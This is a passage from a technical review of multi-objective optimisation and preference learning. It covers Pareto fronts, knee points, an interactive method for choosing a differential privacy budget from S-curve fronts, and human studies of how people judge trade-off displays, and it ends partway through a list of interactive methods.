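| Objectives | Sets of weights | Pairs to compare for dominance | Testing time |
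|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 55 | 9 days |
| 3 | 66 | 2,145 | 55 days |
| 5 | 1,001 | 500,500 | 2.3 years |
| 9 | 43,758 | 957 million | 100 years |

Nine objectives isn't extreme, since the car cab design problem that Jiang and colleagues used has nine. A computer can still make 957 million comparisons in seconds or minutes, but running 43,758 slow tests is impractical.

These counts measure the grid, not the front. A front can have infinitely many points, or fewer points than the grid. With the Chebyshev utility, the 11 sets of weights for two objectives find all nine laptops, and the laptops at the two ends are each found twice. With a weighted sum, the same 11 sets would find little more than the two ends. Extra objectives don't always enlarge the front. If the maker adds video export speed as a third objective, and it rises exactly in step with processor speed, the grid grows from 11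 to 66 but the front is still the same nine laptops. The grid count is a fair guide when the objectives conflict and the front is a smooth surface, because the surface then gains a dimension with each objective.

Fronts tend to grow with the number of objectives. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites a study of artificial problems in which the front contained under 5% of all solutions with two objectives and about 50% with seven.

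A good approximation can have far fewer points than the full front. An approximation set with tolerance $\varepsilon$ contains, for every attainable outcome, a point that would match or beat it on every objective if the point's scores were a fraction $\varepsilon$ higher. According to *A Polynomial-Time Inner Approximation Algorithm for Multi-Objective and Parametric Optimization* (2025), there is always such a set whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$, though the exponent rises with the number of objectives. With a tolerance of 25%, the four laptops with speeds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 can stand in for all nine. Our buyer would then pick (0.4, 0.6), with a regret of 0.14. Under a Chebyshev utility, a buyer loses at most a fifth of their best utility at this tolerance.

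The list can be even shorter if averages of listed outcomes can stand in for unlisted ones. The two laptops at the ends of the range would then cover all of it. This works for investments, which can be mixed, but not for laptops.

### Exact fronts in integer problems

Some problems are hard because there are too many designs to check, even when checking each one is quick. Deciding which of 50 projects to fund means choosing among $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. *An semidefinite programming-based ε-constraint method for the bi-objective single-row facility layout problem* (2026) explains that a finite set of designs has a finite front, and that several designs can share one point on it. In a single-row layout, a planner chooses the order of departments along a line. Reversing the order doesn't change the distances between departments, so if both objectives depend only on those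 distances, every point on the front has at least two layouts. A decision-maker who cares only about the objectives needs just one layout for each point.

The usual way to find such a front exactly is the ε-constraint method, which optimises one objective while setting minimum levels for the others. The laptop maker would first find the fastest laptop, (0.9, 0.1), then the fastest with a battery score above 0.1, which is (0.8, 0.2), and so on. The first nine rounds each give one design, and the tenth has no solution, so the list is complete. Each round is an optimisation problem in which the solver has to prove that no better design exists, which is usually much harder than finding a good one. With three objectives, the method has to vary two minimum levels together, which takes many more rounds.

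Linear problems with continuous choices are easier. Their fronts can be infinite, as *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025) notes, but they consist of flat pieces, so a computer can store them by their corners. With yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, the points between two corners usually don't exist because they would require partial choices.

Some algorithms solve only weighted sums, which takes less computation but misses every point in a hollow of the front, such as the laptop at (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier three-laptop example. Ceyhan does not list the front at all. His chatbot turns each user request into one optimisation problem and shows the result, so the computation grows with the number of requests rather than the size of the front, but the user sees only the trade-offs they thought to ask about.

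### Filling in the gaps between known points

Hartikainen and Ojalehto's method, PAINT, estimates the rest of a front from points already on it. It links neighbouring points into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, then keeps only the pieces that introduce no dominance among the new points or between them and the known ones. For the wastewater plant, this produced 4,272 pieces, which they cut to 608 by dropping any that lay inside a larger one.

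Building the approximation took about 19 hours on top of the three days for the 195 points. After that, the software answered each of the engineer's requests in less than a second instead of more than half an hour. He looked at four estimated outcomes and asked for the real front points nearest to two of them, which took just over half an hour each. He chose the second. It used 5% more chemicals than the estimate and produced slightly less biogas, but was slightly better on the other three objectives. The session took a couple of hours and needed the engineer for only about one hour.

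PAINT moved most of the computing to before the engineer sat down, but did not reduce the total. The 91 hours of preparation were enough time to compute about 150 direct requests, and the engineer made three requests before he started asking for real points. Computing in advance seems worthwhile when an expert's time is scarce, although the evidence comes from one engineer who already knew the software.

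PAINT doesn't show how to build an estimated outcome, so the user learns the design settings only after the search for the nearest real point. It also can't detect a break in the front. If nobody could build the three middle laptops, PAINT would still draw a line from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), and a buyer could spend time choosing a laptop at (0.5, 0.5) that doesn't exist.

### Assuming a shape

If we know what kind of curve the front is, a few points can determine all of it. Yang and colleagues' S-curve for privacy and accuracy has only four unknown numbers. A laptop maker who knew that the front was a straight line could build the two end designs and draw the rest.

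A wrong assumption about the front's shape produces a wrong front that looks reliable. If the real middle laptop were (0.4, 0.4), the straight line would still put it at (0.5, 0.5). People also rarely know the shape in advance, particularly with more than two objectives. Yang and colleagues had a derivation for one simple model and good fits on real datasets.

### Showing only part of the front

A method could also show only a few representative points. This shortens the display but usually doesn't reduce the computation, because the method has to find the front before it can choose points from it. Choosing them can also be hard. With two objectives, the points lie in order along a curve, and *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* gives a fast exact algorithm for choosing the best few under one criterion. With three objectives, the points need not have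 such an order. Any scatter of points can lie on a tilted plane without one dominating another, and nobody knows a fast exact way to pick well-spread representatives from an arbitrary scatter.

Another option is to show only the knees, the points where the trade-off bends most. At a knee, a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2026), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, note that there is no widely accepted way to quantify this and sort the existing methods into three families. Suppose the laptop maker has five designs, at (0.2, 0.8), (0.45, 0.75), (0.7, 0.7), (0.75, 0.45) and (0.8, 0.2).

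- Angle-based methods, which work only with two objectives, look for the sharpest corner. Here it is (0.7, 0.7), where a gain of 0.05 on either objective costs 0.25 on the other.
- Utility-based methods look for the point that the most weighted sums favour, or whose loss would hurt the most. The design at (0.7, 0.7) is the best one for two-thirds of all weightings.
- Boundary methods look for the point farthest from the line between the two ends, or from the equivalent surface with more objectives. That is (0.7, 0.7) again.

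The angle-based and utility-based methods start from a set of points already on the front, so they require computing those points first. Giovannelli and colleagues' method avoids that step. For each set of weights in a weighted sum of the objectives, they calculate how the best design's scores would shift if the weights changed slightly, and use that to find the steepest local exchange rate between objectives. They then search for the weights that make this rate as low as possible. A version that takes less computation uses only the size of each objective's gradient and usually finds a similar point. Both versions work for any number of objectives.

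The approach requires first and second derivatives of the objectives, or approximations of them. It also requires conditions that hold if, for example, every objective being minimised is strongly convex. These requirements are not guaranteed to hold for a black-box simulator or a list of laptops. The search can also end at a local knee instead of the sharpest one.

No version of the knee depends on the person's preferences. On the five-laptop front, our buyer would slightly prefer (0.45, 0.75), so recommending the knee would leave a regret of only 0.07. On the original nine laptops, the trade-off is the same everywhere, so there is no knee. A knee is a good default when the front has a sharp bend, and it might also be worth marking on a full front.

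### Why did the one-pick method ask only once?

Yang and colleagues give two different reasons why Ungredda and colleagues showed the front only once. In their review of earlier work, they attribute this to the computational difficulty of generating the estimated front. In describing their experiments, they say instead that the original method assumed a perfect decision-maker. They cite only the 2022 paper.

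Neither of the two papers gives computation as a reason for asking the person only once. In 2021, Ungredda and colleagues wrote that surrogate predictions need few resources compared with real tests, and presented the dense front as an advantage of using surrogates. They were concerned that an early front would be less accurate and would differ more from the final designs, making it more work for the person to choose again at the end. They left repeated questions to future work. In 2022, Ungredda and colleagues wrote that they deliberately allowed only one interaction so that the person would do no more than in the usual approach of picking from a finished front. They added that their way of updating the weights extends directly to several picks.

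Each additional predicted front takes another 30,000 quick predictions per objective, which add negligible time compared with one more slow test. One of Yang and colleagues' baselines was a version of the method that shows fronts repeatedly, so repetition was feasible with two objectives.

A second pick could still narrow down the weights, even if the decision-maker makes no errors, as both papers assume. Such a person would give the same answer twice if shown the same front twice, but each new test changes the predicted front.

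Yang and colleagues may have meant the expense of the real tests behind an accurate front. That would be a good reason to ask late, but not to ask only once, because a second front doesn't require repeating the tests. Their explanation could also become true with more objectives. Ungredda and Branke wrote in 2023 that beyond two objectives the number of Pareto-optimal solutions rises drastically, which makes the front harder to approximate and harder for a person to grasp. But the 2021 problems all had two objectives, and the 2022 problems had at most three. On problems of that size, asking only once was a choice to limit the person's effort, and the computation needed is no reason to avoid asking again.

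## Does picking repeatedly from whole trade-off curves beat pairwise comparisons?

The one-pick method shows one front, once, and assumes the person never makes a mistake. Yang and colleagues show a new front in every round and allow for mistakes. They choose each front for what the person's pick should reveal about their preferences, even if no real design could reach that front. In their simulations this beat pairwise comparisons, although some of their assumptions about how people pick from a front favour their method.

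Their decision-maker is a developer who must choose how much of a model's accuracy to give up for differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Apart from a tiny allowance for rare failures, the change can make no result more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, where $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget.

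That factor is 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 16$, which Yang and colleagues give as Apple's setting for keyboard predictions, it is almost 9 million. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) write in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that there is no standard way to choose $\varepsilon$, partly because practitioners struggle to understand what a given value guarantees. A trade-off curve shows how much accuracy is lost at each value, but one of its axes is $\varepsilon$, so the person choosing has to understand what those values mean. Yang and colleagues designed the method mainly for experts who understand them.

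### Why the front is an S-curve

In this problem, the developer can set one objective, privacy, directly. They fix a privacy level and tune the other training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, until the model is as accurate as possible. No model with at least that much privacy is more accurate, so the tuned model is on the front, barring ties. (This is the ε-constraint method from the last section, but the ε in that name is not the privacy budget.) Repeating this at every privacy level would trace the whole front, which we can write as a function $h(p)$, the best accuracy at privacy level $p$. Here $p = -\log \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, so a higher $p$ means more privacy.

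An earlier approach, *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, used Bayesian optimisation to estimate the front from measured accuracy alone, for any private algorithm. Yang and colleagues instead worked out what shape to expect. They took a very simple classifier with one coefficient and added random noise to that coefficient to protect privacy. The noise causes an error only if it is large enough to flip the coefficient's sign. For the kind of noise they used, that happens with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-C\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is larger when the coefficient is large compared with the noise it needs. The accuracy is therefore

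$$1 - \tfrac12 e^{-C\varepsilon}.$$

If $C = 1$, the accuracy is 50.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 55% at 0.1, 82% at 1 and almost 100% at 10. Plotted against the logarithm of $\varepsilon$, accuracy starts flat, climbs steeply and flattens out again. This derivation assumes that the classifier would never be wrong without the noise.

For more complicated models the argument is looser. With extreme privacy the noise drowns out the data, with very little privacy the model does about as well as an ordinary one, and accuracy must pass from one level to the other in between. They model the front as

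$$h(p) = b + \frac{L}{1 + e^{k(p-c)}},$$

where $b$ is the lowest accuracy, $L$ is the distance from there to the highest, $k$ is the steepness of the drop and $c$ is the privacy level halfway down. Both axes run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. They also tried a lopsided S-curve, the Gompertz curve, which is the exact shape for the simple classifier. Both fitted the tuned accuracy well on all the datasets they tried, including some where only part of the S was visible.

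The model assumes that accuracy is equally variable at every privacy level, although Yang and colleagues suspect that training is less stable when privacy is strong.

### Asking about curves that may not exist

Any setting of the four numbers gives a curve that the method could show, and the person picks their favourite point on it. The curve doesn't have to match the real front, because the method uses the pick only to learn the preference weights. This avoids a problem with the one-pick method, where a wrongly predicted front could misdirect the last tests.

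The method interprets the pick by replacing the continuous curve with a dense row of points and applying the usual choice model, as if the person had picked from a very long menu. The utility is Chebyshev, with weights on privacy and accuracy.

Some curves reveal a person's weights more precisely than others. Suppose $L = 0.95$, $k = 10$, $c = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, which is near the middle of the range Yang and colleagues assume before seeing any data. A person with weights of 0.2 on privacy and 0.8 on accuracy would prefer a privacy level of 0.22, on the upper flat part of the curve. More privacy reduces accuracy only slightly there, so with $T = 0.2$ they would pick a point 0.08 further along about 70% as often as their favourite. If the drop comes earlier, at $c = 0.3$, their favourite is close to the steep part, and they would pick a point 0.08 further along only 36% as often. Their choices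 on the second curve would therefore reveal their weights more precisely.

The weights are unknown, so the method chooses which curve to show by the knowledge gradient, using a pick from the curve instead of a two-way answer. The knowledge gradient measures how much that pick is expected to improve the final recommendation. The curve shown can be imaginary, but the recommendation is a privacy level on the real front $h$, and its expected utility averages over uncertainty about both $h$ and the weights.

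### The loop

The method alternates between testing and asking. In the testing step, it uses the same knowledge-gradient rule to choose the privacy level where a measurement should improve the recommendation most. It then tunes the training settings at that level, trains a final model with the best settings, and updates the S-curve. In the asking step, it chooses a hypothetical curve, shows it, and updates the weights from the pick. At the end, it recommends the privacy level with the highest expected utility.

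Yang and colleagues also describe a version that compares the value of the next test with the value of the next question and does whichever is worth more. In their experiments, they strictly alternated between tests and questions.

### Six datasets and six rivals

For two of the datasets, Adult and Dutch, the models were simple logistic regressions trained on tables of personal data. For the other four, the image collections CIFAR-100, SVHN, SUN397 and PatchCamelyon, the model was a network of 85.8 million parameters already trained on other images, with less than half a percent of it retrained. Each run had 20 steps, counting both tests and questions, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

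The experiments used simulated decision-makers, with each one's weights drawn at random and picks generated from the choice model with $T = 0.2$. They measured the error in the learned weights and the regret.

All six rival methods modelled the objectives with Gaussian processes. They differed in how they questioned the person:

- Ozaki and colleagues' method chose pairs by information gain.
- Astudillo and Frazier's chose them at random.
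- A third rule drew plausible utility functions from the posterior and let them nominate the options to compare.
- A fourth looked for the answer that would most improve predictions of later choices.
- A fifth was a version of EUBO that showed four options at once.
- The last was the one-pick method, which Yang and colleagues altered so that it showed a fresh predicted front in each round and allowed for errors.

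On both tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch, the new method learned the weights more accurately than every other method throughout. Its regret was also lower on Adult. On Dutch, the ordinary S-curve version did well in the early steps, but the Gompertz version finished with the lower regret. On the four image datasets, both versions had smaller errors and lower regret than the other methods.

### Which part did the work?

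This comparison can't show that curves make better questions than pairs, because the new method also models the front differently. The other methods have to learn how several training settings affect privacy and accuracy, while the new one fits four parameters to one curve. The altered one-pick method also performed worse than the new method, even though it too shows whole fronts.

Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. To isolate the front model, they gave every method the true weights and compared regret on CIFAR-100. The S-curve had lower regret than the Gaussian processes, even when it tested random privacy levels and the Gaussian processes used the knowledge gradient to choose theirs. So the new method would probably have won the full comparison even with pairwise questions.

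To isolate the questions, they gave every method the true front and measured the error in the weights.

| | Pair | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Highest error | In between |
| Chosen by knowledge gradient | In between, about equal to random curves | Lowest error |

This is the cleanest evidence for front queries so far, and it fits the earlier calculation that a pick from nine laptops reveals more than the best single pair when $T = 0.2$. It also shows that the choice of question matters about as much as its format, since carefully selected pairs did as well as unselected curves. A designer who can't draw a sensible front could make up much of the difference by choosing pairs well.

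Yang and colleagues count one pick from a curve as the same amount of work as one choice between two options, and they measure error in the weights instead of regret. They don't say whether the pairs could include hypothetical outcomes, as the curves could. If the pairs came only from the true front, part of the curves' advantage came from a wider choice of questions.

### A picker who is equally careful with everything

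The simulated people match the method's assumptions unusually closely. They have Chebyshev utilities, their weights come from the distribution the method uses as its prior, and their mistakes follow its choice model exactly, with the same temperature for a curve of many points as for a pair. All three matches also help the pairwise methods in the ablation. Only the shared temperature could bias the comparison towards curves, because nobody knows whether real people judge a whole curve as carefully as two options.

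Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examined a similar assumption in robotics. Their robot learned what a person wanted from routes across a coloured grid, either by asking them to compare two routes or by asking for a demonstration, in which they steered the whole route. A demonstration is in effect a pick from every possible route, so we might expect it to reveal more, and it did when the simulated people were careful. When they were erratic, comparisons revealed more, even if they were equally reliable at both. An erratic person choosing from every route will often pick one that reveals little about their preferences, whereas a well-designed comparison leaves such routes out.

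People may also be more reliable on one kind of question than the other. In one trial, seven people used an interface that made steering deliberately awkward. They were close to perfect on comparisons and worse on demonstrations, and the robot learned better when it estimated a separate reliability for each type of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose our laptop buyer picks from the nine laptops with a temperature of 0.4, but the method assumes 0.2. If the buyer mistakenly picks (0.6, 0.4), the probability of their true weighting should fall from 11% to 7.5%, but the method cuts it to 4%, and later answers have to correct the error.

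Yang and colleagues report that their method isn't sensitive to the temperature. They simulated people with $T = 0.2$, assumed 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 when learning, and found no significant difference in error. This tests a moderate error in the assumed temperature. A check on the main result would keep $T = 0.2$ for pairs and make choices from curves noisier, since a longer menu would probably have that effect.

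Ghosal and colleagues estimated the temperature by assigning people preferences to answer by, which made every mistake visible. The same method could work here, with the developer picking from a few curves as if accuracy mattered three times as much as privacy, then comparing a few pairs using the same weighting.

### What a temperature of 0.2 means

The temperature $T$ has no meaning of its own, because the choice model depends only on utility divided by $T$. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, for this model in general, doubling every utility has the same effect as halving the temperature.

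This matters for hypothetical curves, because the Chebyshev utility doubles when all the scores double. If the maker showed our buyer nine imaginary laptops, each twice as fast and twice as long-lasting as the real ones, the effect in the model would be the same as lowering $T$ to 0.1, and the chance of picking the favourite would rise from 46% to 74%. Real people don't obviously become more careful when the options are better. A rule that can invent its own curves may therefore tend to select ones with high scores, on which the simulated person makes smaller mistakes relative to the scores. Rescaling to between 0 and 1 limits this effect, but a curve that stays accurate up to a privacy level of 0.8 still offers much better options than one that drops at 0.3.

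The scale also depends on the range of $\varepsilon$ that the developer sets beforehand. Yang and colleagues used 0.01 to 16 for three image datasets and 0.01 to 64 for SUN397. A budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ gets a privacy score of 0.38 on the first range and 0.47 on the second. The same weights therefore describe different preferences on the two ranges, so the method can't apply what it learned about a person on one range to the other.

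### Near-duplicates on a curve

A curve contains many points that are almost the same, and the choice model handles those badly. Under the model, the ratio between the chances of picking any two options doesn't depend on which other options are shown. Our buyer picks (0.3, 0.7) over (0.5, 0.5) 81% of the time. If the maker offers the (0.5, 0.5) laptop in four colours the buyer doesn't care about, the model gives each colour its own share, and the chance of picking (0.3, 0.7) falls to 51%.

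*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts that Gérard Debreu raised this objection in his 1960 review of Duncan Luce's book on choice. Pitis gives a modern version in which a chatbot has 11 equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The choice model gives the paraphrases 91% of the picks and the one different response 9%, where a sensible person would be close to even. In a smaller example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, but if the menu lists "dog", "cat" and "feline", the model predicts that a third of them will say dog.

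This problem affects only the curves, since a pair has no third option, and how much it matters depends on how the method spaces the points. Making evenly spaced points denser does no harm, because every stretch of the curve gains points in proportion. But points can be evenly spaced in privacy or in accuracy, and on an S-curve these are very different. On the typical curve from before, accuracy falls only from 0.94 to 0.69 between privacy levels of 0 and 0.4. Even spacing in privacy puts 40% of the points in that region, and even spacing in accuracy puts 27% there. For a person with equal weights and $T = 0.2$, the model then predicts a pick in that region about 26% of the time with the first spacing and 16% with the second, although the curve on the screen is identical.

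The spacing also changes what the method infers from a pick. Suppose our nine weightings are equally likely and the buyer picks the balanced laptop, (0.5, 0.5). This pick shouldn't count as evidence of a lean either way, and the posterior gives 32% each to weightings that favour battery life and weightings that favour speed. Now suppose we add four near-copies of the fast laptop at (0.8, 0.2) to the display, and the buyer picks (0.5, 0.5) again. In the model, buyers who like speed are likely to pick one of the copies, so picking the balanced laptop counts as evidence against speed. The posterior shifts to 36% for battery life and 27% for speed, although the buyer has told us nothing new.

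The size of the error depends on the noise. At $T = 0.05$, the four colours would lower the chance of picking (0.3, 0.7) only from 99.7% to 98.7%, because the buyer almost never picks the worse laptop in any colour.

The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because Yang and colleagues generated the simulated picks from the same model they used to interpret them. Near-duplicates therefore distracted the simulated people exactly as the model predicts, whereas a real person looking at a smooth line doesn't see a row of points.

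Pitis describes one known repair, the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups and makes similar options compete mainly with each other. It suits laptop colours better than points on a curve, where any boundary between groups would be arbitrary. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses the same problem for robots that learn from human movements, which also vary continuously. Its method accounts for how similar the options are, so a cluster of near-copies counts for little more than one option. Applying it to a trade-off curve would require finding out from people how far apart two points must be before they see them as different. A simpler precaution would be to rerun the learning with two different spacings of the points and check that the recommendation stays the same.

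### What has followed

The study has since appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Preferred Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2026). There seems to be no independent replication or published critique. Other work from 2026 still uses pairwise comparisons, including the archetype method of Dubey and colleagues and the exact knowledge gradient of Wu and Gardner.

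Part of the reason may be that the method doesn't transfer easily. It needs two objectives, a control that sets one of them directly, and a known shape for the front. Dubey and colleagues' problems, with six to eight objectives, meet none of these conditions. The ablation has fewer requirements because it concerns only the questions. Repeating it on another problem with two objectives would take no expensive tests, since the experimenter supplies the true front.

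## How well do people judge many options at once?

Yang and colleagues write that pairwise comparisons heavily burden the person answering them, while Ungredda and Branke (2023) say they take little effort. Neither team measured the effort. Both could be right, since choosing between two laptops once is easy but making forty such choices in a row is tiring.

They may also mean different things by effort. A question can take a long time, feel hard or lead to mistakes, and experiments with real people suggest that these don't always occur together.

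### How long a question takes

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people, which the team wrote up in 2022. Participants improved either the summary of a news article or the colours of a photo by judging versions that a computer proposed. After four rounds of nearly random versions, a Bayesian optimiser used their answers to propose better ones. Participants stopped when they were satisfied, or after 20 rounds.

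Each person used one of six interfaces. One showed a single version with a rating slider, and another showed two versions to compare, with ties allowed. The other four showed several versions at once, which people rated with sliders, ranked without ties, ranked with ties, or ranked with ties on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent".

The table compares judging a pair with ranking on a scale. The times in seconds are approximate because they were converted from the coefficients of Ou and colleagues' statistical model. The ratio of time per round to time per version implies that each ranking round had four versions.

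| Task | Pair, per round | Ranking of four, per round | Pair, per version | Ranking of four, per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40 s | 67 s | 19 s | 18 s |
| Photos | 7 s | 22 s | 3.4 s | 5.5 s |

Ou and colleagues conclude that showing more versions lengthens a round but not the time per version. Their results support this for summaries, where their test of the pair against the ranking with ties favours "no difference" by about 14 to 1, but not for photos, where their results table shows a significant difference in time per version. One possible reason is that people spend most of their time on summaries reading, and reading time grows in proportion to the number of summaries. People take in a photo at a glance, so they spend more of the time comparing, and four photos make six pairs to compare.

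People who ranked four options at a time took about as many rounds as people who compared pairs, roughly seven per article and nine per photo. Each ranking took longer, so they spent about 60% longer on an article and three times as long on a photo, and they were not significantly more satisfied with the result. A ranking of four has 24 possible outcomes, so it can provide up to 4.6 bits of information, against one bit for a pair, and might have been expected to reduce the number of rounds. The optimiser may partly explain why it didn't, since Ou and colleagues had to adapt EUBO, a rule designed for pairs, and they expect a rule built for rankings to do better.

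They still recommend ranking on a scale when a method can ask only a few questions, and comparing pairs when speed matters. The first recommendation rests largely on the utility that the optimiser learned from the answers. This is weak evidence because each interface had its own model with its own scale. For the summaries, the results table also puts pairs ahead of ranking, which contradicts the text.

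People who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could rank two versions as equal. A front contains many neighbouring points that are nearly equal, so asking people to pick a single point probably also forces them to claim a preference they don't have.

The main limit of this experiment for our purposes is that participants saw no trade-offs between objectives. People can like or dislike a summary or a photo as a whole, but a point on a front is a set of numbers, and how quickly someone can judge it depends on how the display presents the numbers.

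### How to show a front

A plain chart is enough for two objectives, but with three or more, every display has to leave something out.

A scatterplot matrix has a small chart for every pair of objectives, which means three charts for three objectives, ten for five and 36 for nine. Each chart leaves out the other objectives, so an efficient option can look like a bad one. Suppose the laptop maker adds lightness as a third objective. A laptop at (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) looks worse than one at (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) on the chart of speed against battery life, although it is far lighter. The viewer also has to find the same laptop on every chart.

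Parallel coordinates give each objective its own vertical axis, side by side, and draw each option as a line that crosses every axis at its score. All the scores stay visible. But on a Pareto front, any two lines must cross or touch, because an option whose line stayed above another's on every axis would dominate it. A front of 100 options therefore has 4,950 pairs of lines that meet. The display also shows trade-offs clearly only between neighbouring axes. With five objectives, that covers four of the ten pairs, and reordering the axes changes which four.

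A heat map shows the front as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each objective and colours for the scores. This avoids tangled lines, but colours make small differences in score hard to judge. Multidimensional scaling, one of four displays tested in *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation*, draws each option as a dot and places similar options close together. It gives an overview of a large set, but viewers can't read an option's scores from its dot's position.

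Interactive decision maps plot two objectives and treat the others as minimum requirements. The chart might plot speed against battery life, with one curve for all laptops that score at least 0.2 on lightness, a second for those that score at least 0.4, and so on in different colours. A stricter requirement can only remove laptops, so each curve lies inside or along the previous one, and the chart looks like a contour map. Sliders set the requirements for a fourth and fifth objective, and moving one redraws all the curves. The person picks a point on a curve, and the computer finds the matching design.

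These maps work for three to about eight objectives, but the computer has to approximate the whole front first. The viewer also sees only one setting of the sliders at a time, so to judge whether a little more of the fourth objective is worth having, they must remember what the map looked like before they moved the slider.

### Do the charts help people choose well?

To test a display, a researcher needs to know which choice was right, and that depends on the chooser's preferences. In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) used measures based on the rank and score of the chosen option. They compared scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts, which draw each option as a polygon around a centre. People decided faster with heat maps, but no chart gave a strong advantage in accuracy.

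In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic compared parallel coordinates, scatterplot matrices and tables. They first gave participants simple reading tasks, so that a bad choice wouldn't just reflect a misread chart. They suggest using decision time as the tie-breaker when two displays lead to similarly accurate decisions.

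In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues tested a harder skill, whether people can use a trade-off chart to find efficient options themselves. They gave 142 people a problem in which a factory discharges waste into a lake. Discharging more waste brings in more money but makes the water dirtier and raises the risk of tipping the lake into a permanently worse state. Participants used one, two or three sliders to set the discharge over a century, first with one objective, then two, then three, making nine decisions in all. They earned between $7 and $17, depending on how close they came to the front.

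Half of the participants had a chart that changed as they moved the sliders, and the others saw six fixed pictures of example settings. Each participant's score was the share of randomly generated strategies that lay further from the front than their own, so setting the sliders at random would give an average score of 0.5. The table shows the four decisions where the two groups differed significantly.

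| Objectives | Sliders | Score with interactive chart | Score with fixed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

In a study by Oprean and colleagues, people did well with one objective. With three, those who could explore freely did worse than random settings would have. The researchers suggest that the other group may have done better because they copied a good example, or because they had to think harder when they couldn't try things out. They conclude that trade-off charts alone stop being enough as problems get more complex. Everyone made the decisions in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

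The experiment also removed the story for half the participants and called the objectives A, B and C. People who knew about the lake correctly answered 59% of the questions about how the system worked, against 28% for the others. But they scored lower on two of the one-objective decisions, where the task was to maximise money alone (0.78 against 0.92 and 0.82 against 0.93). Perhaps some of them were unwilling to pollute even an imaginary lake. If so, they were considering an objective that the chart didn't show. Oprean and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to add context because it improves decisions, a claim that fits the comprehension results better than the scores.

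The most worrying result for preference learning comes from the two-objective decisions. Both groups faced the same lake, but people with the interactive chart mostly chose similar strategies and favoured clean water more often, while the choices of people with the fixed pictures were more spread out. A method that inferred weights from those choices would have learned different preferences from the two groups, partly because of the display.

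### More objectives, less attention

The number of objectives matters even when people see few options. *Effects of many conflicting objectives on decision-makers’ cognitive burden and decision consistency* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which people made repeated choices between options that didn't dominate one another. The researchers varied the number of objectives and measured burden through bodily signals, behaviour and self-reports. More objectives significantly increased the burden and made people's decisions less consistent. People coped by considering only some of the objectives. Dy and colleagues similarly found signs of a possible ceiling on how many dimensions people take into account.

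A choice model can absorb some inconsistent answers. Ignored objectives are worse, because the same mistake recurs. Suppose a buyer's true weights are 0.3 on speed, 0.4 on battery life and 0.3 on lightness, and the maker shows two laptops:

- Laptop A scores (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), so its Chebyshev utility is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33.
- Laptop B scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), so its utility is 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

The buyer should prefer B, and with $T = 0.2$ the choice model gives them only a 16% chance of picking A. But a buyer who has stopped reading the lightness scores will pick A every time. After a few such answers, the method will estimate a very small weight for lightness and recommend a heavy laptop with growing confidence.

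Pairwise comparisons don't stop people from taking shortcuts, since a pair with nine objectives still contains 18 numbers. A front of 100 such points contains 900, so people would presumably rely on shortcuts even more, though the study doesn't test that.

### Effort that people feel

The time people take to choose is a poor guide to how much effort they feel they are making. In *An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection*, Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues had people choose a portfolio with either a heat map or parallel coordinates. The parallel-coordinates group found the method easier, felt it took less effort and had less trouble deciding, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took.

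*A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems* (Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues, 2013) extended this to three ways of presenting a large set of efficient options. Participants searched by setting and revising the levels they wanted on each objective, and evaluated the problem again several weeks later. The display considerably changed how people searched, but apparently not how consistent they were over time. Participants' opinions of the displays also disagreed with the objective measures on some points, so asking users which display they like may not identify the one that works best.

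An experiment at the University of Malaga shows the same gap. It had 164 economics and business students, each of whom used one of three interactive methods to balance economic, social and environmental objectives:

- E-NAUTILUS starts from a poor outcome and repeatedly offers a few points that are better on every objective. The person picks one, and the next set starts from there, until they reach the front.
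- NIMBUS shows a solution on the front and asks the person to say, for each objective, whether it should improve, stay as it is or get worse.
- The reference point method asks for a desired level on each objective and returns four efficient solutions, one more than the number of objectives.

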